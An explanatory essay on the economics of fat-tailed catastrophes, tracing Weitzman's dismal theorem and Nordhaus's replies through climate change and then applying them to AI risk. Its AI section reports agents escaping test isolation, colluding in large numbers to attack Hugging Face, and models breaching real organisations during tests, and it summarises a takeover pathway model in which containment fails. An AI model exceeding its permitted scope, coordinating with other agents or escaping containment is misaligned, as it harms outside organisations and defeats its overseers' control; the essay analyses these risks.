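# Fat-tailed catastrophe economics: from climate change to AI risk

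## What fat tails are and how they entered the economics of catastrophe

The economics of catastrophe studies how much a society should spend to avoid disasters that are very unlikely but very large. Economists developed much of it around climate change, where the most likely outcomes are costly but bearable and nobody knows quite how bad the worst ones could be. In 2009 Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that those worst outcomes can outweigh everything else in the calculation, even at very small probabilities. William Nordhaus of Yale, a pioneer of climate economics, replied that this holds only under narrow conditions. Some economists now apply Weitzman's reasoning to advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

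### Valuing an uncertain future

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with its benefits. When the outcome is uncertain, economists usually measure both in expected utility. Utility represents how well off people are at a given level of consumption, and expected utility is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Economists average utility rather than money because losing a dollar hurts more when people have less, and a disaster can impoverish a whole society.

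How much more it hurts depends on the utility function. The usual choice in this literature is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, which Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, described as the most widely used family for fitting utility functions to data. Its formula is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where C is consumption, scaled so that today's level is 1. The parameter η (eta) is relative risk aversion: how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. That value, the marginal utility, works out at C^(−η). At η = 1 the formula breaks down and the natural logarithm of C takes its place. "Constant" means that η is the same for rich and poor, so that halving consumption always raises marginal utility by the same factor.

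Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took 2 as a plausible value for η, which makes utility −1/C. With today's consumption set to 1, utility is −1 and marginal utility is 1. At a tenth of that consumption, utility is −10 and marginal utility is 100. At a hundredth, they are −100 and 10,000. As consumption approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

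A small probability of a very large loss can therefore greatly reduce expected utility. If a society has a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its consumption, its expected loss is 0.9 percent of consumption, but its expected utility is −1.09. It would accept a certain cut of about 8 percent to eliminate the risk, a share that economists call its willingness to pay. If the possible loss is 99 percent, at the same 1 percent chance, the expected loss rises only to 0.99 percent, but the society's willingness to pay rises to about 50 percent.

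### Thin, fat and power-law tails

The tail of a probability distribution is its far end, where the extreme outcomes lie. A tail is thin if its probabilities fall at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution (the bell curve), and fat if they fall more slowly. The standard example of a fat tail is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−a). Doubling x divides that chance by about 2^a, however large x already is, so a smaller a means a fatter tail.

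The table compares a normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has a power-law tail. The Student-t distribution here has three degrees of freedom, so its tail exponent is 3. Each entry is the probability of landing at least that far from the centre in a given direction.

| Distance from the centre | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 in 740 | 1 in 35 |
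| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 130 |
| 10 units | 1 in 130 billion trillion | 1 in 940 |

(The unit is each distribution's scale parameter. For the normal that is the standard deviation; the standard deviation of this Student-t is about 1.7 units.)

Uncertainty about the spread of a normal distribution gives the forecast fatter tails. Suppose a forecaster is sure that outcomes are normally distributed but has to infer the standard deviation from four past observations. Those observations are compatible with a range of standard deviations, some of them large, and the forecast of the next outcome should average over the whole range. The result, called the posterior predictive distribution, is in this case a Student-t, and the larger standard deviations fatten its tails. More observations thin the tails, but no finite number makes the distribution normal. Weitzman calls the forecaster's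 problem structural uncertainty: not knowing the parameters or form of the process that generates outcomes, as opposed to not knowing which outcome a known process will produce.

Fat tails matter for cost-benefit analysis because they can make it unsafe to ignore events beyond a given level of rarity. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrates this with building codes. Planners might prepare for the hundred-year earthquake, ignore anything rarer, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They can test that rule by including the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. Often the answer hardly changes, because the extra damage from rarer earthquakes is too small to offset their lower probability. But sometimes the safe distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles.

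Authors disagree about which distributions count as fat-tailed. Weitzman includes every distribution whose tail falls more slowly than exponentially, such as the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Others include only power laws. Nordhaus noted that no definition is generally accepted and described a three-class scheme in which only distributions with a bounded range are thin-tailed, the normal distribution is medium-tailed, and power laws are fat-tailed.

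Weitzman based his definition of a fat tail on expected marginal utility. If Y is the logarithm of consumption, marginal utility under CRRA is exp(−ηY), and its average over all outcomes is given by the moment generating function of Y. Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed when this function is infinite. Nordhaus objected that this definition is the same as the condition for Weitzman's result, which makes the result a tautology. That seems a fair warning about the term, though it leaves open whether real risks meet the condition. Weitzman's fat tail is also in the logarithm of consumption, where each one-unit fall divides consumption by about 2.7, so a power law there is much more severe than a power law in consumption itself.

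### From Posner to Weitzman

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, applied cost-benefit analysis to civilisation-ending disasters in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He defined a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. He chose four: asteroid impacts, a particle-accelerator accident that converts the Earth into exotic matter, climate change and bioterrorism.

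The odds are much easier to estimate for some of these risks than for others. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of the book, pointed out that asteroids are the only one of the four whose distribution of harms scientists can estimate objectively, from tracked orbits and old craters. They estimate an average of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts. For accelerators, one laboratory's upper bounds on the yearly probability of catastrophe ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Nobody had attempted a formal risk assessment for abrupt climate change. Parson was persuaded by Posner's call for more attention to each risk, but thought that it rested on separate arguments for each and that the common analytic framework was thin and unevenly applied.

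Climate economists were meanwhile arguing about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits. Nordhaus recalled that most earlier analyses had favoured modest cuts in emissions at first and tighter ones later. In his account, the Stern Review, a study that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, was the first to disturb this view, and it set off the argument over discounting. In the standard formula, the discount rate is pure impatience plus η times the growth rate of consumption. The η term reflects the reasoning that richer descendants will value an extra dollar less. Stern put pure impatience near zero and η at 1. Over two centuries, such choices matter more than almost anything else in the calculation. A million dollars of damage 200 years from now counts as about $137,000 today at a discount rate of 1 percent, and as $58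 at 5 percent.

Weitzman thought uncertainty about the extremes might matter more than the discount rate. His main example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and a best estimate of 3°C, but said it could not exclude substantially higher values.

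The mathematics came from outside climate economics. In *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), the econometrician John Geweke showed that the existence of expected utility under CRRA is "fragile", because a small change in the assumed distribution, or in what people know beforehand, can make expected utility infinite. According to Nordhaus, Geweke was working on models of economic growth in which people learn from data. When consumption is lognormal, expected utility is finite for every value of η if people know the mean and variance, but if they have to learn them from data, it is minus infinity for the values of η above 1 that Weitzman and Nordhaus use.

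The table above shows roughly why. If its units are units of log consumption and η stays at 2, falls of 3, 5 and 10 units take utility to about −20, −148 and −22,000. We can multiply the size of each by the chance of a fall at least that large. Under the normal distribution the products shrink quickly, from 0.03 to 0.00004 to practically nothing, so the far tail has a negligible effect on expected utility. Under the Student-t they grow, from 0.6 to 1.1 to 23, and keep growing further out, so expected utility has no finite value. A fall of 10 units would leave people with one part in 22,000 of today's consumption, and they would starve long before that. Much of the later dispute between Weitzman and his critics was about whether such outcomes belong in the calculation at all.

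Weitzman called Geweke's note pioneering and adopted its central example. By October 2007 he was circulating a version of his own argument as a working paper, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His 2009 article gave the argument the name it still has, the "dismal theorem". Nordhaus responded with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). In 2011 both restated their positions in the same journal symposium, Nordhaus in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* and Weitzman in a separate article.

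### AI on the early lists

Hostile machines were on these lists from the start, usually near the bottom. Posner imagined superintelligent robots that might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", as quoted in the libertarian outlet Mises Daily. According to Parson, Posner left them out of his analysis because they would become a real threat only after decades of scientific advance.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so "nightmare scenarios" whose worst cases might compare with that of climate change. The others were biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (the accelerator accident), pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He allowed that each might deserve its own application of the theorem, but he did not feel that any was nearly as critical as climate change, and he admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He supported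 that judgment with two cases and made no similar argument about computers. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, and for large asteroids, that astronomers know the orbits and the record of past collisions.

Nordhaus cited much the same list as a reason to doubt the theorem. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he included runaway computer systems and "enslavement by advanced robots", and suggested that such risks may be even more uncertain than global warming because biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics. In his 2010 draft, he concluded more mildly that climate change may not be the dismal case, but that enough other candidates exist, from "robotic enslavement" to earthquakes and financial meltdowns, to justify careful attention to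 tail events.

More recent writers emphasize AI. In the Giblin Lecture of May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made advanced AI his first case study. He invoked the dismal theorem in arguing that even a modest chance of extinction justifies large spending. The Australian Treasury published the lecture as *The economics of human extinction*. A 2026 essay in the magazine *Resources* cites Weitzman's later work on fat tails and describes AI as "like climate change on steroids", because some experts expect its catastrophic risks within years, while the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away.

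## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the case that the tail dominates

The dismal theorem concerns how much consumption people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the future. Weitzman proved that this amount can rise without limit when people have to learn from experience how widely outcomes vary and nothing restricts how bad the outcomes can get.

### From an unknown spread to an unlimited price

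The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting all damage from climate change. Weitzman works with the logarithm of C, which he calls Y. If Y is 0, consumption has not changed, and if Y is −2.3, it has fallen by 90 percent.

An extra unit of future consumption is worth its marginal utility, exp(−ηY). People may also mark down the future out of impatience, by a factor β. The price of a sure future unit is the average over all possible futures:

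E[M] = β · E[exp(−ηY)]

Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. Its average is high when people might become poor, because a guaranteed unit of consumption helps them most when they have little else.

Uncertainty enters through the equation Y = μ + sZ, where μ is the expected value of Y, Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and s is the spread, which sets how far a shock of a given size moves consumption. If people know s and the shocks follow a bell curve, the price is finite and equals β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). Thousands of economics articles rely on this formula or close variants.

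The people in Weitzman's model know μ but not the spread, s. Their prior gives each possible spread a weight of s^(−k), where k can be any number. A larger k puts less weight on large spreads. Weitzman argues that decisions should not depend on the units of measurement (scale invariance), and that only a prior of this form guarantees this.

They then see n independent observations of Y and update by Bayes' rule. A very wide distribution spreads its probability thinly, so each observation multiplies the weight on a large s by roughly 1/s. After n observations, the weight on a large s falls as s^(−(n+k)). Weitzman treats n as a rough measure of what people have learned from experience and k as a measure of what they knew beforehand.

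Averaging the bell curves over all possible spreads, with these weights, gives a Student-t, as it did for the forecaster with four observations. Its density is proportional to

[1 + (y − μ)² / (n·v)]^(−(n+k)/2)

where v is the variance of the observations. Far from the centre, this density falls as the distance to the power −(n+k). (The chance of landing beyond a given distance falls one power more slowly, so the distribution strictly has n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, although Weitzman gives n + k.)

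The last step is to multiply this density by marginal utility, exp(−ηy), and integrate over all y. As y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially while the density shrinks only as a power of |y|. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power-law decline, so the integral is infinite.

The result does not require the shock to follow a bell curve. If the shock is fixed at one unit below its mean, consumption falls by a factor of exp(s), where s is the spread. Marginal utility then grows as exp(ηs), while the weight on the spread falls as s^(−(n+k)). With η = 2 and n + k = 10, their product is about 0.05 at a spread of 10 but 23,000 at a spread of 20, and it keeps growing. The same would happen even if no shock could exceed a known multiple of s, because people would still not know how large s is. The result also holds for other utility functions, as long as relative risk aversion stays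 above zero as consumption approaches zero.

Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, reduced the theorem to four assumptions:

- people are averse to risk;
- growth in consumption equals a mean plus a spread times a standardised shock;
- the spread is uncertain, with a power-law prior;
- people have only a finite number of observations from which to estimate it.

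The first and last are hard to dispute, but the prior is the most debatable. Weitzman acknowledged that the price would be finite if the prior fell faster than any power of s. He replied that the price would then depend on the details of that prior, which somebody would have to know in advance.

### The floor on consumption

An infinite price is no use to a policymaker, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption. He called it D, for death, because it represents a starvation level. He tied it to λ, the value-of-life parameter, which is the rate at which people trade consumption against the risk of death. Someone who faces a small extra probability q of dying needs about λq of extra consumption to be equally well off. If death has a utility of zero, the floor follows from λ:

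D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

The formula requires η > 1. With η = 2, it simplifies to 1/(1 + λ), so a higher value of life lowers the floor.

Weitzman estimated from studies of how individuals trade money against risk that λ is roughly 100 times yearly consumption, which puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's level. He presumed that λ would be much higher for the end of civilisation or of life on Earth, and tried 1,000 as an example. He claimed only that the approach was better than the alternatives, not that it was natural.

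Weitzman holds marginal utility at D^(−η) when consumption falls below the floor D, so the price is finite for any finite λ. The dismal theorem is that, for any given n and k, the price grows without bound as λ does.

A worked example shows how this happens. In it, η is 2, there is no impatience, and the median forecast is for consumption to stay at today's level. The standard deviation of log consumption is 0.5, so a fall of one standard deviation leaves people with 61 percent of today's consumption. The table gives the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption under a normal distribution and under a Student-t distribution with the same standard deviation and three degrees of freedom. Three observations produce this Student-t when k is 1.

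| Floor on consumption | Matching λ | Price, normal | Price, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.65 | 5.8 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 1.65 | 107 |

Under the normal distribution, even a floor of 0.1 makes no difference to the price, because consumption almost never gets near it. Under the Student-t, the price keeps rising as the floor is lowered, reaching about 4,100 at a floor of 0.0001.

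*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) described this as a race in the extreme tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. In the example, consumption has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of dropping below 0.01 and about a 1 in 12,500 chance of dropping below 0.001. The deeper drop is only about a third as likely, but it makes an extra unit of consumption worth 100 times more.

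The floor also shows why the infinity in the theorem matters less than it might seem. Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, noted that if marginal utility has an upper bound, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. Weitzman agreed that a bound removes the infinity, and his own floor imposes one. He worried that the answer then depends on the bound. In the table, an analyst could defend a price of 1.8, 5.8 or 107 by choosing a different floor, and nobody has good evidence about which floor is right.

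### A price for the next unit, not a measure of the total loss

The theorem gives the value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption, not the total loss from climate change or the amount society should spend to prevent it. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, stressed this distinction and showed that where the stochastic discount factor is the right tool, the best amount to spend on protection is still finite.

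The example helps explain why. Suppose society could guarantee everyone at least 1 percent of today's consumption, even in the worst future. The price of the next sure unit would then be at most 5.8. The first small amount of protection is enormously valuable because it removes the states in which people have almost nothing, while further protection is worth much less.

Weitzman used the price as his main indicator because it simplified the mathematics, and he expected other measures, such as willingness to pay, to behave similarly. He argued that if damage rises steeply enough with temperature, willingness to pay to avoid fat-tailed uncertainty approaches 100 percent of consumption as λ grows. But he added that this does not mean society should spend 100 percent of consumption on climate change. Most real policies lower the odds of a bad future at some cost, rather than delivering a sure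 unit of consumption in every future, and the theorem alone does not determine how much those lower odds are worth.

### Why more data does not cure the problem

Enough evidence makes the problem go away for any fixed floor. Weitzman showed that if λ stays the same while observations accumulate, the price converges to the value people would calculate if they knew s. The probability of reaching the floor eventually becomes too small to matter, even after weighting it by the marginal utility there.

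The convergence is not uniform, however. For any number of observations, some value of λ is high enough to make the price arbitrarily large. An analyst who was sure of λ could collect data until the tail stopped mattering, but Weitzman's analyst is not sure of λ, so a sceptic can always ask what would happen if the floor were lower. The analyst also most needs evidence about the tail, which arrives slowest because catastrophes are rare. Most observations are of ordinary outcomes, which mainly reveal the middle of the distribution.

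This point is mathematically sound, but its practical importance depends heavily on how little people know. If the Student-t in the example rested on 22 observations instead of three, the price would be about 1.7 at all three floors. It would not start to climb until the floor was around a trillionth of today's consumption, a level that has no meaning for living people. The theorem would still hold, but it would not matter in practice. The case that the tail dominates therefore also requires n and k to both be small, so that the tail is fat at levels of consumption people could experience.

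Weitzman thought that climate change was such a situation, because humanity is adding greenhouse gases at a rate with no known precedent. He used the same reasoning to judge which other catastrophes qualify. He suggested that each observation in the model might stand for the findings of one scientific or economic study. But studies that share data and methods are not independent observations, which weakens the analogy. If they were independent, a few dozen would be enough to keep the tail from dominating in an example like this one.

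### The climate numbers of 2009

To show that the problem was more than theoretical, Weitzman estimated the tail of climate sensitivity. He took the 22 peer-reviewed studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had cited in 2007 and treated them as equally credible. From each study's probability distribution, he found the level of warming that had a 5 percent chance of being exceeded. These levels averaged 7°C, with a median of 6.4°C. He concluded that a doubling of carbon dioxide had about a 5 percent chance of causing more than 7°C of warming and, from a looser reading of the same distributions, about a 1 percent chance of causing more than 10°C.

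He then added a feedback that those studies left out. Warming can release carbon dioxide and methane from permafrost, wetlands and perhaps the sea floor, which causes more warming. In the standard formula, climate sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where 1.2°C is the warming without any feedback and g is the strength of the feedbacks. In 2006, Margaret Torn and John Harte had used a 420,000-year record from Antarctic ice to estimate that the released gases add about 0.067 to g.

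That small addition has a large effect when g is already close to 1. At a sensitivity of 3°C, where g is 0.6, the extra feedback raises the warming to only 3.6°C. At a sensitivity of 7°C, the warming rises to 11.5°C, and at 10°C it rises to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the last two figures down. His base case for a doubling of greenhouse gases was a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries.

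He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and they are sensitive to his assumptions. If the added feedback were half as strong, the 1 percent level would be about 14°C instead of 22.6°C. How he combined the studies was also contentious. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman explained that he had treated them as different models that might each be right, whereas Nordhaus treated them more like repeated measurements from one correct model, which implies a thinner tail. Weitzman allowed that the chance of exceeding 10°C might be 2 percent rather than 5, but he thought the substance of his argument would still hold.

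The estimates date from 2009, and Conte and Kelly reported that later work had significantly narrowed the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, especially at the upper end. But they knew of no study that had tested whether probabilities in the upper tail follow a power law or fall exponentially, which is the distinction that matters for the theorem.

It is hard to choose between curves from the data because curves with very different tails can give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary outcomes. Weitzman later fitted a power-law curve and a normal curve to the upper half of the distribution. Both gave a 50 percent chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15 percent chance of exceeding 4.5°C, but the power law gave a 1.4 percent chance of exceeding 10°C, while the normal gave 7 in 10 million.

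### From temperature to consumption

Whether a fat tail in temperature produces a fat tail in log consumption depends on the damage function, which converts warming into lost consumption. Nordhaus's model, the best known in climate economics, used a function in which losses rise roughly with the square of warming at first and more slowly later. Weitzman calculated that this put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19 percent of output. If the economy grew by 2 percent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, as if growth had been 1.9 percent. He noted that with damages this mild, extreme warming looks negligible almost regardless of the analyst's other assumptions. He added that Nordhaus had never intended the function for such high temperatures.

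Weitzman preferred a damage function in which the share of consumption that survives falls exponentially with the square of warming. It gives almost the same results as the usual function below 5°C but increasingly severe losses above that. He could not prove that his version was better, but he argued that nobody could disprove it.

Weitzman's preferred damage function does not bring people to the edge of starvation at the temperatures he estimated, though. If 2.5°C of warming reduces consumption by 2.5 percent, a figure within the range he considered, his function implies a loss of about 80 percent at 20°C. Consumption would not fall to 1 percent of its starting level until warming reached about 34°C. Starting from his climate estimates, an analyst has to assume either much more severe damage or a longer temperature tail for the theorem to have its full effect. Weitzman argued in defence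 that uncertainty accumulates at each step from emissions to temperature to regional weather to human welfare, so the final loss should have a fatter tail than temperature alone.

*Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test of the theorem to estimates of the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Estimates from two of three widely used models did not support the theorem, while those from the third did at low discount rates. This kind of test measures the tails that modellers have built into their models, so it cannot show whether they chose the right damage function.

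### What Weitzman concluded

The first of Weitzman's three main conclusions was that the burden of proof falls on economists who ignore the tail. When theory gives a general result, such as the gains from free trade, economists usually expect anyone who rejects it in a particular case to explain why. Weitzman likewise asked analysts who work only with the middle of the distribution to show why the bad tail does not change their answer.

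Weitzman argued that a lack of evidence is itself a reason to take a possible catastrophe more seriously, because it makes the tail fatter. Scientists, by contrast, often set aside tiny probabilities that rest on little evidence, because they cannot distinguish them from zero. He accepted that prior knowledge could justify giving the tail less weight if it gave strong grounds for believing that total damage has a limit. A risk that threatens only a small part of a society's wealth has such a limit, but he did not think that climate change did.

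Computer simulations do not automatically meet the burden either. Economists often estimate expected utility by drawing thousands of random futures and averaging the results. In the worked example with a floor of 0.001, about 97 percent of the price comes from futures in which consumption falls below 0.01. A simulation with 1,000 draws would miss all of those futures about three times in four, and the estimated price would then typically be about 3 or less instead of 107. Weitzman therefore wanted modellers to sample the worst scenarios much more heavily, down to losses of 99 percent of consumption or more.

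He also argued that climate policy should look more like catastrophe insurance than like the smoothing of consumption over time. He calculated that, with λ at 1,000, a society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. In the usual analysis, cutting emissions shifts consumption from people today to their descendants, so how much to cut depends largely on the discount rate. The theorem holds for any positive β, which suggested to him that the argument about discounting might be secondary. But he conceded that discounting still matters, because for any fixed λ, a catastrophe far enough in the future counts for almost nothing today.

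On the insurance view, the main reason to cut emissions is to make the worst outcomes less likely. On Weitzman's power-law curve, the chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C is 0.2 percent if greenhouse gases settle at the equivalent of 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide. It rises to 3.2 percent at 700 parts per million, roughly where he thought the standard analysis would let them settle. He also argued that a policymaker who finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally credible should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because wrongly ignoring a fat tail does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one.

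Weitzman wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, and warned against abandoning it because of the theorem. He warned equally against treating λ as just another number to look up and plug in. He thought economists could still compare policies, but should tell policymakers that the results might be badly wrong, depending on what they had assumed about extreme damage and where they had cut off the tail. He also thought economists should spend less effort refining the most likely estimates and more learning how fat the tail is and what it would cost to thin it.

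Weitzman did not claim to know how much more caution the theorem justified. He acknowledged that such a precautionary principle, taken too literally, might freeze all progress. Some remedies for climate change, including nuclear power and geoengineering, might have tail risks of their own, and he left open how to weigh those against the tail risk of warming.

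## The case for applying the theorem to AI

Weitzman thought the dismal theorem applied more to some disasters than to others, and he wanted analysts to judge each case by asking whether prior knowledge (k) and evidence from experience (n) are both small.

By this test, the record of orbits and collisions gives asteroids a high n, and natural selection gives engineered crops a high k. Climate change has neither advantage: Weitzman saw no record of comparable outcomes and no principle that would dampen the response. He judged a climate cataclysm within two centuries, at 1 percent, to be roughly 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact of the size that occurs once in 100 million years. (His own figures imply a ratio nearer 5,000, which does not affect the point.)

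He never ran the test on computer systems.

### What would be uncertain about AI

In the theorem, a shock of ordinary size is multiplied by an unknown spread, s. For climate change, Weitzman loosely matched the shock to the rise in carbon dioxide and s to climate sensitivity. For AI, the shock might be a design error, a badly specified goal or an attack by a malicious user, and s would be how much the system's capability amplifies the damage. For example, a bug does far more harm in a system that runs a power grid than in a spreadsheet. The amplification depends on how many copies of the system are running, what they can reach and how much they can do before anyone stops them.

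This is only an analogy, and s has no agreed unit for AI. Climate scientists at least have a formula for climate sensitivity and dozens of studies that estimate it.

A high-k argument for AI would have to show that something limits s. Naudé (2022) proposed one such limit in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that AI systems of the time worked in "small worlds", narrow domains with well-defined choices, and therefore posed little threat of catastrophe. He called existential risk from AI science fiction, although he wanted economists to improve their tools for fat-tailed catastrophes. His argument holds only while systems stay narrow, and developers now build agents that browse, write code and operate other software.

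Human resilience is another candidate for limiting s. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and might adapt after modern institutions collapse. That is a good reason to distinguish collapse from extinction, but it does less to limit s, because the theorem needs only a collapse in consumption, and a few scattered survivors would be very poor.

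Weitzman allowed an exception for risks confined to a small part of society's wealth. AI does not clearly qualify for it, because firms and governments are using the same few models across the whole economy.

AI looks worse than climate change on n. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI risk with drug safety. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so a regulator mainly needs to learn how often a new drug causes it. For advanced AI, analysts cannot list the harms they would need to assign probabilities to. People in Weitzman's model are better informed, since they know which quantity they are forecasting and are unsure only of its spread.

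### The breaches of 2026

AI agents did provide some data in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

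Whatever these breaches cost was negligible relative to world consumption, so they belong to the middle of the distribution. They show that agents can get out of a test environment, but not how the damage would grow if the agents were much more capable. Entering them mechanically into Weitzman's formula would even make catastrophe seem less likely, because each would count as another observation in which consumption barely changed, which raises n and lowers the estimate of s.

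That reasoning fails if s is rising. Weitzman's formula treats s as fixed, and he noted that learning about the tail is much harder when the underlying process keeps changing. AI developers replace their models within months, so old evidence loses value. If two independent observations arrived each year and each lost half its weight every year, their total weight would never exceed that of four new observations. In the worked example with a floor of 0.001, the price of a sure unit of future consumption was 107 after three observations and about 1.7 after 22.

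The breaches are more informative about k because they weaken two reasons for expecting a thin tail: that developers can confine their systems, and that separate systems fail independently. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 percent chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and the probability of 700 or more joining would be less than 1 in 10^1,000. If a shared cause can sway most of them at once, that probability is the probability of the shared cause. The Hugging Face attack is still one observation rather than 700, and it happened in a test built around hacking, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

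### What experts' estimates measure

With so little data on outcomes, many people rely on expert judgment. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

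Such answers depend heavily on the wording and on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast date moved by more than 69 years when Grace's team asked about the full automation of labour instead of machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 percent, but the audience had chosen to attend and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

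Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent, with no time limit.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

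These are answers to three different questions.

The narrowest range of estimates comes from AI systems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are far from independent.

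A fat tail concerns how quickly probability falls as losses grow. The wide disagreement among human experts is not a fat tail, because each expert gave the probability of a single event. If we weight the 1,321 answers equally, the combined forecast is their mean, 16.2 percent, the same as if every respondent had said 16.2 percent. A question about one level of loss gives only one point on the curve of probability against loss, and forecasts that pair a lesser catastrophe with extinction give two.

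Even disagreement among experts about the size of the loss would not be enough to produce a fat tail. Suppose each expert had a bell curve for future log consumption, and some curves were much wider than others. The average of any finite number of bell curves has a thin tail, because far from the centre it falls about as fast as the widest of them. How to pool conflicting estimates matters a good deal, as Nordhaus argued about climate studies. But a power law appears only if the forecaster's prior also gives weight to arbitrarily wide curves.

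### Attempts to model the tail

Fault trees work backwards from a disaster to the events that must combine to cause it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. In their model, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

- superintelligence can arise through self-improvement;
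- people build the system that starts the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the system safe goals fail;
- the system does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to these conditions. If each had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 53 percent. The tree shows where a safeguard could prevent catastrophe, but it treats catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not, so it gives no distribution of losses.

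Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive a distribution of losses. In his model, a control parameter fluctuates at random. It might represent computing power, a system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. There is no loss until the parameter crosses a threshold. The system then jumps to a new state, and the loss grows as some power q of the parameter's excess over the threshold. The chance of a loss greater than y is therefore the chance that the excess is greater than a constant times y^(1/q).

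Perrier concludes that losses can follow a power law, but this depends on his assumptions about the parameter. If the excess has a power-law tail with exponent a, so does the loss, with exponent a/q. If the excess has an exponential tail, the loss has a thin tail when q is at most 1 and a fat tail that is not a power law when q is greater than 1. If the excess has an upper limit, so does the loss. In his main example, the system's state changes with the square root of the excess, so if losses grow with the square of that change, q is 1 and the loss inherits the parameter's tail.

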